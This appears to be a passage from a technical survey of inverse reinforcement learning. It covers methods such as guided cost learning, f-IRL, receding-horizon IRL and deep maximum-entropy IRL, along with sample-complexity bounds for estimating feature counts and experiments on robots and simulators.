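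Finn and colleagues also had to add the demonstrations to the samples when they trained on small batches. Otherwise, the objective often diverged to infinity, as with the runaway reward in the previous example. In a test on a simulated point mass with a known answer, leaving out the importance weights gave the right average path but far too much variation around it, while leaving out the entropy term in the controller's objective gave no variation.

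The method improves the controller using a linear model fitted near the current trajectory, so it assumes that the system behaves almost linearly there. The number of samples needed to fit this model grows in proportion to the size of the state, unless the algorithm shares data between time steps. That number is manageable for a robot arm with 26 or 40 state variables, but may not be for thousands of pixels. The trajectory model, exp(R(τ))/Z, also omits transition probabilities, so it suits systems with little randomness.

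### A robot that stacks dishes and pours almonds

Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. The robot had two tasks: putting a plate gently into a slot of a dish rack, and pouring almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm. When the researchers had earlier tried writing a reward for the dish task by hand, the robot cracked a plate.

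Success in the dish task meant placing the plate in the right slot without breaking it. The score in the pouring task was the share of 15 almonds that landed in the cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and form of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy learned with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
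| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic in the raw inputs | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The comparison is fair to relative entropy IRL in the amount of data, because it had more samples than guided cost learning on both tasks. It had 100 samples against 90 on the dish task, and 150 per cup position against 75 and 130 on the pouring task.

When Finn and colleagues fixed the finished pouring reward and trained a new policy on it for new cup positions, only 34% of the almonds landed in the cup. This is the most informative result for anyone who wants a reward and not just a policy. They explain that the reward fits only the region the samples covered, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward on hard tasks, which gives up the main advantage of IRL over cloning.

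The pouring task used a camera, but the reward network never received its images. Finn and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on 3,000 images from the demonstrations. They kept two of the image points it had learned to track. The coordinates and velocities of those points, eight numbers in all, were the robot's only information about the target cup's position. They also tried to learn the reward directly from pixels, but failed because too many rewards fitted the demonstrations.

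The network needed regularization even though its input contained no pixels. One penalty discouraged the reward from changing at an uneven rate along a trajectory, and another encouraged it to rise steadily as a demonstration approached its goal. When the reward was learned without the first penalty, a simulated arm never got a peg into a hole.

### Matching the states visited

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, drop trajectories as the thing to match and compare how often the demonstrator and the learner are in each state. Let ρ_E(s) be the demonstrator's share of time in state s and ρ(s) the learner's. The method minimises an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and its gradient with respect to the reward's parameters θ is

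(1/αT) × cov( Σ h(ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)), Σ ∂R(s)/∂θ )

Here T is the trajectory length, α sets how strongly the learner randomises, both sums run over the states in one trajectory, and the covariance is over the learner's trajectories. The function h depends on the chosen divergence, and for the relative entropy from demonstrator to learner, h(u) = −u. Gradient descent then raises the reward of states in trajectories through regions that the demonstrator visits more often than the learner does.

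The algorithm does not need to list the states, because it gets the ratio ρ_E/ρ from a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish demonstrated states from the learner's. It still has a planning loop, in which a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the current reward in every iteration.

The gradient is weakest when the learner is furthest from matching the demonstrator. If the learner never gets near the demonstrator's states, the ratio is close to zero in all its trajectories and hardly varies, so the covariance gives no useful gradient. Ni and colleagues observed that this slowed learning in high dimensions. They replaced half of the learner's trajectories with demonstrations, which biases the gradient until the two distributions match.

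With one demonstration of a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the best version of f-IRL earned 82% of the expert's return, against 54% for a maximum-entropy baseline. With 16 demonstrations, the scores were 84% and 81%. On a one-legged hopping robot, there was no gap even with one demonstration. Unlike the pouring reward, these rewards could be reused to train new policies from scratch, which earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four robots. Ni and colleagues used the simulator's physical state in these tests, not images.

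### Matching a few steps at a time

Long trajectories make importance weights unreliable, so Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, match short ones. At each moment of a simulated run, their algorithm samples many sequences of K control signals, such as steering and braking, and simulates where each leads. It gives a sequence the weight

ω ∝ exp( −(1/λ) × (C + λ Σ uₖᵀΣ_n⁻¹vₖ) )

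where C is the total cost of the states reached, vₖ is the sampled control at step k, uₖ is the average control around which the algorithm samples, Σ_n is the covariance of the control noise, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient compares the demonstrator's next K steps with the weighted average of the samples. The algorithm then applies the first control of the weighted average and repeats the process from the next state.

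On the hopping robot, where a run lasts 1,000 steps, the learner improved quickly with K = 5 but stalled at a return of about 1,100. With K = 20 it reached 3,072 and passed 3,000 in under a million simulated steps. With K = 100 it reached 3,083 but needed more than ten million steps to pass 3,000. Consequences that take more than K steps to appear don't affect the matching, so the right K depends on the task.

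Xu and colleagues prove that if every local match has a relative entropy below ε, the learner's and demonstrator's state distributions over T steps differ by less than T√(ε/2). This bound grows linearly with T, which improves on behavioural cloning, whose error can grow with the square of T. But the difference cannot exceed 1, so for a 1,000-step task the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000002.

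The method needs a simulator that can restart from any state the run reaches, so it cannot learn directly on a real car. It also assumes that the cost is the sum of a state-dependent term and a quadratic penalty on the controls.

Xu and colleagues tested their receding-horizon method on raw images in CarRacing, a simulated driving game with 96-by-96-pixel observations. Without control noise, it earned 40% of the expert's return, f-IRL earned 9%, and two adversarial methods, which train the policy against a discriminator, earned nothing. The receding-horizon car stayed in its lane and took sharp bends, but drove too slowly. The f-IRL car learned to follow a straight road but still could not make a sharp turn after 30 million steps. On Ant, whose state has 111 numbers, the receding-horizon method and f-IRL were level, at 86% and 87%. Short horizons therefore showed an advantage on CarRacing's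 images but not on Ant, although earning 40% of the expert's return with a resettable simulator is far from solving the problem.

### Doing without the planning loop

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes a different approach, based on the fact that the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, ln π(a|s), is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. If the commuter takes the river road with probability 0.8 and the hill road with probability 0.2, those probabilities are reproduced exactly by rewards of ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the river road, ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the hill road and zero for the forced moves that follow.

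That reward only restates the commuter's habits. Every other reward that fits has the form ln π(a|s) + c(s) − γ × (average of c over the next states), for some function c. To choose one, the analyst has to supply a fact about the reward, such as the known value of doing nothing in each state. More generally, the analyst picks action probabilities μ(a|s) and states what the average reward g(s) under them should be. The algorithm then solves

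Q(s, a) = ln π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × (average of Q over the next state and an action drawn from μ)

and the reward is R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′|s)Q(s, a′) + g(s).

A classifier estimates ln π from the recordings, and a series of regressions solves for Q. Because μ is fixed, the algorithm doesn't optimise a policy and needs only recorded states, actions and next states, not a simulator. The demonstrator must try every action sometimes, and errors grow large when some actions are very rare, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is hard to estimate. The supplied fact must also be true for the reward to remain usable after the transitions change. To compare policies under the original transitions, ln π is enough.

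In a synthetic environment with continuous states and 40 actions, the mean squared error of the recovered reward stayed below 0.5, while it rose above 4 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on a single reference action. The experiments used no images, but both steps are ordinary supervised learning, so image-processing networks could in principle perform them.

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, keep the feature counts and remove the search for a reward. A network learns the successor features ψ(s, a), which are the feature counts the learner can expect from state s onwards after taking action a. It learns them from single steps, by making ψ(s, a) agree with φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′). If ψ_E and ψ_L are the overall counts of the demonstrator and the learner, the algorithm scores each action by

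ψ(s, a)·(ψ_E − ψ_L)

and shifts the policy towards actions with higher scores. A learner that pays too many tolls gets a penalty for tolls until its count comes down.

The difference ψ_E − ψ_L is the maximum-entropy gradient. Ziebart and colleagues added up these differences over many steps to build the reward weights, but successor feature matching uses only the latest difference. When the counts match, the difference is zero, leaving no reward to transfer to a new map. The method also does not maximise entropy, so it does not determine which of the matching policies the learner ends up with.

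The algorithm imitates well. Given one demonstration without the actions, it beat its rivals' average score by 16% across ten simulated control tasks, and one training run took about two and a half hours on a single graphics processor. Its performance depended on the features it learned during training. Features trained to predict the next state did best, while those from an untrained random network did poorly on the walking and running robots but well on a four-legged one. All ten tasks supplied the simulator's state, and Jain and colleagues mention video only as a future use.

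## Estimating the demonstrator's feature counts from few demonstrations

Extra computation can make the learner's feature counts more accurate, but not the demonstrator's, which are averages over the recordings. Another fortnight of commuting would have produced slightly different averages. Maximum-entropy IRL matches the recorded averages, including the part that is due to chance.

### How many recordings a count needs

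Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. A feature's discounted total along one trajectory is then at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 10. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far the average of m independent numbers from a known range is likely to fall from the true mean. For a feature count it gives

P(|estimated count − true count| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2m(ε(1 − γ))²)

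The product ε(1 − γ) is the error as a share of the largest possible count. An error of 1 is a tenth of that maximum, so the right-hand side becomes 2 exp(−0.02m), which drops below 5% at 185 demonstrations.

IRL needs all k counts to be accurate at once. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the k separate probabilities, a rule known as the *union bound*. Abbeel and Ng combined these two steps in their 2004 proof. Multiplying the right-hand side by k, setting it equal to an acceptable risk of failure δ and solving for m gives

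m = ln(2k/δ) / (2(ε(1 − γ))²)

With δ = 0.05 and an error of 1, this is 300 demonstrations for 10 features. For 28,224 features, one for each brightness value in the Atari input, it is 697. Having 2,800 times as many features only multiplies the number of demonstrations by 2.3, because k is inside a logarithm. The permitted error matters more, since halving it quadruples the number of demonstrations, to about 1,200 for 10 features.

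These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the counts. It therefore has to cover the worst case, where a count is 0 in half of the recordings and 10 in the rest. If a commuter's mornings are nearly identical, far fewer recordings give an accurate average. However, the formula assumes independent recordings, and twenty drives from the same rainy fortnight provide less information than twenty spread over a year.

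The length of a recording hardly matters in this calculation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the total weight, so a 1,000-step recording improves the average little more than a 50-step one. Donahue, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Efficient Feature Counts for Inverse RL*, report that most existing algorithms perform poorly when there are only a few long demonstrations, and they propose a new estimator for this case.

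### From inaccurate counts to lost reward

Errors in the counts matter because they can cost the learner reward. Abbeel and Ng worked out how many demonstrations guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, that the learner's value is at most ε below the demonstrator's. The guarantee covers every linear reward whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1:

m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

Here k also appears outside the logarithm because the error is measured as the straight-line distance between the true and estimated lists of counts, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If each of k counts is off by e, the distance is e√k. To keep the distance fixed as k grows, each count must be √k times as accurate, which takes k times as many recordings.

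Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided this factor. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any single count, however many counts there are. Their bound is

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))²

where ε′ is a third of ε if the algorithm has no other sources of error. They require positive weights, but an engineer can express a negative weight by adding a reversed copy of the feature. This roughly doubles k, which makes little difference inside a logarithm.

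| Guarantee, with 95% confidence | 10 features | 28,224 features |
|---|---|---|
| Every count is within 1 of the truth | 300 | 697 |
| Learner's value is at most 1 below the demonstrator's (Abbeel and Ng) | 12,000 | 79 million |
| Learner's value is at most 1 below the demonstrator's (Syed and Schapire) | 10,800 | 25,100 |

Syed and Schapire don't present this as an advantage of their algorithm. They believe their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method, so the 79 million probably comes from the proof and isn't a real requirement.

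Their algorithm can also use prior knowledge to make up for missing demonstrations. It treats learning as a game in which an opponent chooses the weights under which the learner does worst. If the engineer knows which features are good and which are bad, the learner can do without demonstrations and find the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the bound in their theorem. On their grid of 64 regions, the learner performed close to the expert's level after a few demonstrations, while a program that copied recorded actions and moved at random elsewhere needed many more. Telling the algorithm in advance which regions had rewards reduced the number further. In a driving simulator, they taught five driving styles from a single two-minute recording of each, using 15 features. One driver, who preferred the right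 lane and avoided collisions, spent 59.8% of the time in that lane, and the learned policy spent 60.4%. But they took the driver's figure from the same two-minute recording that the algorithm learned from, so the comparison shows that the algorithm matched the recording but doesn't test whether two minutes were enough to measure the driver's habits.

### Large weights and rich features

Larger weights require more demonstrations for the same guarantee. If the absolute values of the weights add up to W, an error of ε in the counts can cause an error of Wε in the value. Each count must then be W times as accurate, which takes W² times as many demonstrations. Doubling W therefore quadruples the number of demonstrations needed, which is a larger increase than going from 10 features to 28,224 requires.

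Multiplying the whole reward by ten also multiplies W by ten, but this is harmless because the learner still loses the same share of the reward. A large W is a problem when the reward stays between −1 and 1 in every state but still needs many sizeable weights. For example, if each cell of a 128 by 128 grid has its own indicator feature, and the reward is 1 in half of the cells and −1 in the others, W is 16,384.

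Useful rewards on images tend to require many demonstrations. Single pixels can't express how close the ball is to the paddle in Pong, so an engineer who wants to reward closeness could add the product of every pair of pixels as a feature, which makes about 400 million features. Because the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, 1,175 are still enough to estimate all of the counts to within 1. But the reward now needs a separate weight for each place where ball and paddle can meet. If there are 80 such places, each with a weight of 1, W is 80 and the number of demonstrations needed rises by a factor of 80², or 6,400, to about 7.5 million.

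That is a worst case over all rewards with the same W. If someone had written down the ball-and-paddle reward beforehand, 185 recordings would be enough to estimate its average to the same accuracy, because it is a single feature with values between 0 and 1. The additional recordings are needed because the learner has to find the reward among so many others.

Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, obtained a similar result for continuous states and actions. In their theorem, the number of demonstrations grows with the square of a bound on the weights and with k ln k. The extra factor k comes from using Euclidean distance, as in Abbeel and Ng's proof.

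The dimension of the state doesn't directly affect this number, but it does affect how many checks their algorithm has to make. Each check tests, at a randomly chosen pair of state and action, whether any other action would have been better under the inferred reward. The number of checks grows exponentially with the dimension, so at an accuracy of one tenth, each extra dimension multiplies it by about ten. Kamoutsi and colleagues tested the method on a system with one state variable and one action variable, where it needed far fewer samples than the theorem implies.

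### Memorising three routes

A commuter can take route A, B or C to work, and each route has its own indicator feature. Over ten recorded mornings, the commuter takes A five times, B five times and C never. Exact matching gives the routes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the weight on C goes to minus infinity, as it did for the unused toll route.

Ten mornings are weak evidence that someone never takes route C. A person who takes it one morning in ten has a 35% chance of not taking it in any of the ten recordings. The model has memorised the sample and assigns route C zero probability, so its log loss will be infinite the first time the person takes that route.

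One remedy is to match the counts only approximately. The algorithm chooses the highest-entropy distribution among those whose counts are all within a tolerance β of the recorded averages. With β = 0.05, this distribution gives C a probability of 0.05, the most the tolerance allows, and gives A and B 0.475 each.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, explain that this is equivalent to fitting the weights by maximum likelihood with a penalty of β times the sum of their absolute values. Without the penalty, the gradient for C's weight is the recorded share minus the predicted share, or 0 − p(C). When the weight is negative, the penalty adds β to this gradient, so the weight stops falling once p(C) = β = 0.05. For A and B, the recorded and predicted shares differ by only 0.025, which is within the tolerance, so their weights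 stay at exactly zero. The weight on C is ln(0.05/0.475) ≈ −2.25.

The right size for the tolerance is less clear. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give β = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2m)), which is 0.49 for three routes and ten mornings. But any tolerance above a third allows all three routes to be equally likely, in which case the weights are all zero and the algorithm has learned nothing. A tolerance of 0.05 is a guess with ten mornings, because the 95% guarantee requires 958.

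In their experiments, Dudík and colleagues set each feature's tolerance in proportion to its sample standard deviation divided by √m. This is sensible for most features, but it fails for route C, which never appears in the recordings. Its standard deviation is zero, so its tolerance is zero and its weight diverges again. Their theorem for this approach adds a correction that keeps every tolerance above zero.

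They developed the method to map where bird species live, often from a hundred sightings or fewer. The mathematics carries over to IRL when transitions are deterministic, with trajectories in place of sightings and each feature count divided by its largest possible value. They compare the fitted model with the best model whose weights have absolute values adding up to W. With probability 1 − δ, the fitted model's expected log loss is higher by at most

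W √(2 ln(2k/δ)/m)

For 28,224 features and 700 demonstrations, this is 0.2W. The scale of the weights does matter here, so the guarantee is weaker for a demonstrator who follows a reward very consistently.

Dudík and colleagues also analyse a penalty on the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). If only a few features matter, adding irrelevant ones worsens the guarantee for this penalty in proportion to √k, compared with √(ln k) for the penalty on absolute values. Going from 10 features to 28,224 therefore makes the first guarantee about 53 times worse and the second only 1.5 times worse. They point out that the difference may be smaller in practice. Penalising absolute values also sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes the reward easier to read.

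Even an infinite set of features can be usable with a limited sample. Dudík and colleagues used one feature for every possible threshold on a variable such as rainfall, each indicating whether the variable is above that threshold. If the model has to match these features exactly, it memorises the sample, giving zero probability to any value missing from it. If the model only has to match them within a tolerance, the guarantee depends on the features' *VC dimension*, the largest number of data points that they can divide into two groups in every possible way. For thresholds on v variables, this grows only as fast as ln v.

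### Ten demonstrations on a grid

In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning*, Boularias and Chaib-Draa (2010) tested how much errors in the feature counts matter. They gave several algorithms ten demonstrations of 50 steps each on grids where moves succeeded 90% of the time. One algorithm, maximum margin planning, learned once from counts averaged over the demonstrations and once from "bootstrapped" counts.

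Bootstrapping also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal and that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities. The algorithm builds a policy by copying the demonstrator's action in every recorded state and choosing the best action under its current reward in every other state. It then computes this policy's feature counts exactly. The table gives the average reward per step over 1,000 trials.

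| Grid | Features | Demonstrator | Averaged counts | Bootstrapped counts | Copying from the nearest recorded states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 16 by 16 | 256 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 24 by 24 | 144 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 24 by 24 | 576 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

Averaged counts led to almost no reward, even with 16 features. This is consistent with the sampling bound, which for ten demonstrations and 16 features guarantees only that the error in each count is at most 57% of the count's largest possible value. Boularias and Chaib-Draa expect any algorithm that averages the demonstrations in the same way to do similarly badly, although they didn't test maximum-entropy IRL. They also show that without a penalty on the weights, a tiny change in the counts can abruptly change the weights that maximum margin planning finds.

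Sampling error may be only part of the reason for the failure. The demonstrations stop after 50 steps, but the algorithm compares their feature counts with counts for the learner that continue indefinitely. Boularias and Chaib-Draa list this mismatch as a separate problem, and bootstrapping removes both it and the sampling error.

In the last row of the table, every cell has its own feature, so the recordings contain no information about the reward in cells the demonstrator never visited. Bootstrapping no longer helps in this case. Copying the demonstrator's action from the nearest recorded states worked much better, because neighbouring cells on an open grid usually have the same best action.

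Copying did badly on two simulated racetracks, where neighbouring states often require different actions. On one track, the car always started in the same place, the recordings covered most of the states it could reach, and averaged counts were good enough. On the other, the car started at random positions, and maximum margin planning with averaged counts failed to learn a good policy. Bootstrapping did nearly as well as the demonstrator on both tracks, but it needs the full table of transition probabilities, which is not available for images.

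### Matching every function in a class

A deep reward network has no fixed list of features, so the union bound has to cover whole reward functions. Suppose the algorithm can choose among N reward functions with values between 0 and 1. Replacing k with N in the sampling formula gives a number of demonstrations sufficient to estimate the demonstrator's average return accurately under all N rewards at once. The guarantee must cover all N because the algorithm chooses a reward after seeing the demonstrations, and it is likely to choose one under which they look better than the demonstrator's usual behaviour.

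If the class contains every way of labelling n states as good (1) or bad (0), N is 2ⁿ and ln N is about 0.69n, so the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to the number of states. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 million functions. For an error of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 555 million demonstrations. This is a poor forecast of how many a network would need, because networks often generalise from much less data than this kind of counting suggests. But it shows why a guarantee for 28,224 fixed features doesn't automatically apply to a network that reads 28,224 pixels.

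For infinite classes, theorists replace N with a *covering number*. This is the smallest number of functions needed for every function in the class to be within a small distance κ of one of them on all inputs. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) uses covering numbers to analyse GAIL, a method that trains a policy against a discriminator. The analysis measures the gap between demonstrator and learner as

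max over r in 𝓡 of (average of r for the demonstrator − average of r for the learner)

where 𝓡 is a class of reward functions. If 𝓡 contains the weighted sums of k features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1, this gap is the largest difference in any one feature's average. Matching feature counts is therefore a special case. The main result limits how far the gap measured on a finite set of recordings can be from the true gap, and the limit depends on the covering number of 𝓡. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that the process forgets its starting point in the long run.

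A small class makes this gap easier to estimate but less informative. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives the extreme case, a class of only constant functions. The gap is then zero for every learner, including those that earn far less reward than the demonstrator. In the commute example, a class that measures only minutes can't distinguish a learner that pays the same tolls as the commuter from one that pays twice as many.

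The paper's theorem for GAIL therefore assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of functions in the class. The theorem includes a factor for how many functions are needed in this sum. Enlarging the class reduces this factor but increases the sampling error, so the best size is intermediate and depends on the number of demonstrations. The paper suggests using fewer network layers as one way to keep the class small.

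*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) analyses an adversarial algorithm that learns from N demonstrations and a reference policy, with one class of functions for rewards and another for action values. It again uses covering numbers to bound the sampling error. It also uses a version of the *Eluder dimension*, which roughly measures how many times in a row a learner can meet a situation that its earlier data don't settle.

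### Finding every reward that fits

The results so far are about doing nearly as well as the demonstrator. Some researchers want to go further and find the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. Someone with further information could later choose among these rewards.

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that learning this set takes a number of demonstrated actions at least proportional to the number of states, an impossible number when the states are images. The theorem holds even in *linear MDPs*, decision processes in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. It also holds when the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state and the algorithm can query that action in any state.

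Roughly, this is difficult because a reward belongs to the set only if the demonstrator's actions are optimal in every state the demonstrator visits, so the action in a single unexamined state can determine whether a reward belongs. If the algorithm already knows the demonstrator's whole policy, it only has to explore the environment, and the number of exploratory runs depends on d and the length of the task, not on the number of states.

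Lazzati and colleagues respond by replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded one, which they call *rewards compatibility*. They score a reward r by how much the demonstrator would lose under it:

non-compatibility of r = (best possible return under r) − (demonstrator's return under r)

In their example, a person chooses between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup, whose true rewards are 1, 0.99 and −1. The person always takes the muffin. A candidate reward of 0.99, 1 and −1 reverses the order of muffin and cake, so it is outside the feasible set, but its non-compatibility is only 0.01. A reward of −1, −1 and 1 makes the soup the best choice and has a non-compatibility of 2.

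Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without a reward to learn its dynamics. To score a candidate reward, it uses the exploration data to estimate the best possible return under that reward, and the demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's return. In a linear MDP, the demonstrator's estimated return is again the reward weights multiplied by the estimated feature counts. The algorithm accepts the reward if the difference between the two estimated returns is below a chosen threshold.

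Up to logarithmic factors, the number of demonstrations needed to score all linear rewards to within ε grows as H³d/ε², where H is the number of steps in the task. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states unless the reward can be different for every state and action, with no features to connect them.

A low score is weak evidence that a reward is right. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also has a non-compatibility of 0.01, although its values for the two foods the person never chose are far off. A reward of zero everywhere scores 0, the best possible score. The score also depends on scale, so dividing the soup-loving reward by 200 reduces its non-compatibility from 2 to 0.01. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't identify the true reward among the compatible ones, and that linear MDPs are too restrictive for many real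 tasks. They did not test CATY-IRL in experiments.

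## Replacing hand-made features with a neural network

The sampling guarantees for linear rewards assume that some weighted sum of the supplied features comes close to the true reward. Ordinary preferences can violate this assumption, even when the features include everything the demonstrator cares about.

Suppose the commuter can take four roads to work. One is wide and quiet, one is narrow, one is busy, and one is both narrow and busy. The commuter doesn't mind narrow roads or traffic, but hates meeting lorries where there is no room to pass, so takes each of the first three roads on 30% of mornings and the last on 10%. The engineer supplies two features, one equal to 1 on narrow roads and the other equal to 1 on busy roads. Both average 0.4 over the recordings.

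The maximum-entropy distribution with these averages gives the four roads probabilities of 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16. It matches both counts exactly, but it gives the road the commuter hates too high a probability and implies that the commuter mildly dislikes every narrow road and every busy one. Different weights can't fix this, because in a weighted sum, traffic changes a road's reward by the same amount whether or not the road is narrow.

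### Combining features with "and"

A third feature, equal to 1 only on roads that are both narrow and busy, solves the problem. With a weight of ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ −1.10 on this feature and zero on the other two, the model reproduces all four shares. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automated the search for such combinations. Their algorithm, FIRL, starts from a large collection of simple features and returns a reward and the logical conjunctions it depends on, such as "narrow and busy". Levine and colleagues point out that the reward can be used in any new environment where the simple features make sense.

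The researchers tested FIRL in a highway simulator with many irrelevant features. One simulated driver went fast but avoided speeding in the right-hand lane. FIRL mispredicted 22.9% of this driver's actions, compared with 27.0% for maximum margin planning, 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 42.7% for a random baseline. The researchers also tried a version of maximum margin planning that builds extra features by training classifiers, and gave it a relevant speed feature to start from. The policy it learned matched the driver's average speed of 2.410 but still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane.

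FIRL assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so it constructs features to explain the demonstrator's mistakes. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) replaced this assumption with a probabilistic model of the demonstrator. Its prior allows any number of conjunctions but favours a few short ones. The algorithm repeatedly proposes small changes, such as adding a feature to a conjunction, negating a feature or altering a weight, and tends to keep those that make the demonstrations more probable. It has to solve the decision problem again to judge each proposal.

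Choi and Kim tested it on Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects in random cells. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. In their version, the reward is 1 in cells less than 3 from an object of colour 1 and less than 2 from an object of colour 2. It is −2 in cells that are close to colour 1 but not to colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. The other colours are distractors. FIRL needed 21 features to describe this reward, and Choi and Kim's algorithm found four:

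| Weight | The feature equals 1 in cells that are |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | less than 3 from colour 1 and less than 2 from colour 2 |
| −11.53 | less than 3 from colour 1 and at least 2 from colour 2 |
| −7.29 | less than 3 from colour 1, at least 2 from colour 2 and less than 9 from colour 3 |
| 0.51 | at least 9 from colour 3 |

The features with weights 8.61 and −11.53 describe the two regions of the true reward. Colour 3 has no effect on the true reward, so the other two features reflect chance patterns in the demonstrations. Because of them, the total in the penalised region is −18.82 when colour 3 is nearby and −11.02 when it isn't. A reader can spot this overfitting much more easily in the list of features than in the parameters of a neural network.

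Someone still has to supply the simple features. Objectworld has 128 of them, one for each combination of four colours and 32 distance thresholds. A conjunction can include each feature, include its negation or leave it out, so more than 10⁶¹ conjunctions are possible. An image would have a longer list of less useful features.

### Inferring rewards from similar states

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dropped the logical form and assumed only that states with similar features have similar rewards. Their algorithm treats the rewards u at a limited set of states, called inducing points, as unknowns. It measures the similarity of two states with features x and y by a kernel function:

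k(x, y) = β exp(−½ Σ Λⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ)²)

Here β sets how widely rewards vary, and Λⱼ sets how much feature j affects the reward, with zero meaning no effect. The rewards of all other states are r = K′K⁻¹u, where K holds the similarities among the inducing points and K′ holds those between the other states and the inducing points.

The algorithm adjusts u, β and Λ together to maximise the probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model. The objective also includes a term that favours simple kernels and a penalty that pushes most of the Λⱼ towards zero.

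"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" introduced Objectworld to test its method. With 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, the learned reward produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, and adding distractor colours did little harm. Linear maximum-entropy IRL did consistently worse. In the highway simulator, the driver went fast except near the police, so the effect of speed on the reward depended on whether police were nearby. On the training roads, with binary features, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than the other methods. On new roads it was far better, because the other methods had learned rewards that worked on the training roads but used the wrong features.

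Levine and colleagues chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and they expect the linear method to do about as well when someone already knows the right features. Their method can get stuck at a poor solution, so they restarted it from several random starting points. The method's running time grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, because it inverts the matrix K at every step of training.

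### Sending the error back through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner used a neural network to represent the reward in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which they later expanded into *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They chose a network partly because layers of simple nonlinear units can represent complicated rewards compactly. They also wanted speed, since a trained network takes the same time to compute a reward however many demonstrations it learned from. They overstate this advantage by saying that a Gaussian process repeats the cubic-time computation for every prediction, when a program can compute K⁻¹u once after training and reuse it.

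The method follows from the chain rule of calculus. Let θ stand for the network's parameters, R(s) for the reward it gives to state s, and L for the log probability of the demonstrations. Changing θ affects L only by changing the rewards, so

∂L/∂θ = Σ (∂L/∂R(s)) × (∂R(s)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all states. The first factor is the gradient for a reward with a separate weight for each state, which is the demonstrator's visits to s minus the learner's. If D̃ₛ and Dₛ stand for these visitation frequencies, then

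∂L/∂θ = Σ (D̃ₛ − Dₛ) × ∂R(s)/∂θ

Maximum-entropy IRL therefore supplies one error signal per state, D̃ₛ − Dₛ, and computes it the same way whatever the network. *Backpropagation*, the standard procedure for training neural networks, then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the rewards. *Watch This* (2016), which applies the method to driving, describes this as an efficient way of linking the differences in visits to the parameters that matter most. In the algorithm in *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024), the whole step takes two lines of code, one to subtract the visits and one to pass the result to the backpropagation routine.

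For a linear reward, ∂R(s)/∂w is φ(s), so the formula becomes the difference in feature counts. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that a network with one linear output, connected directly to all the inputs and without a bias term, reproduces the 2008 method exactly.

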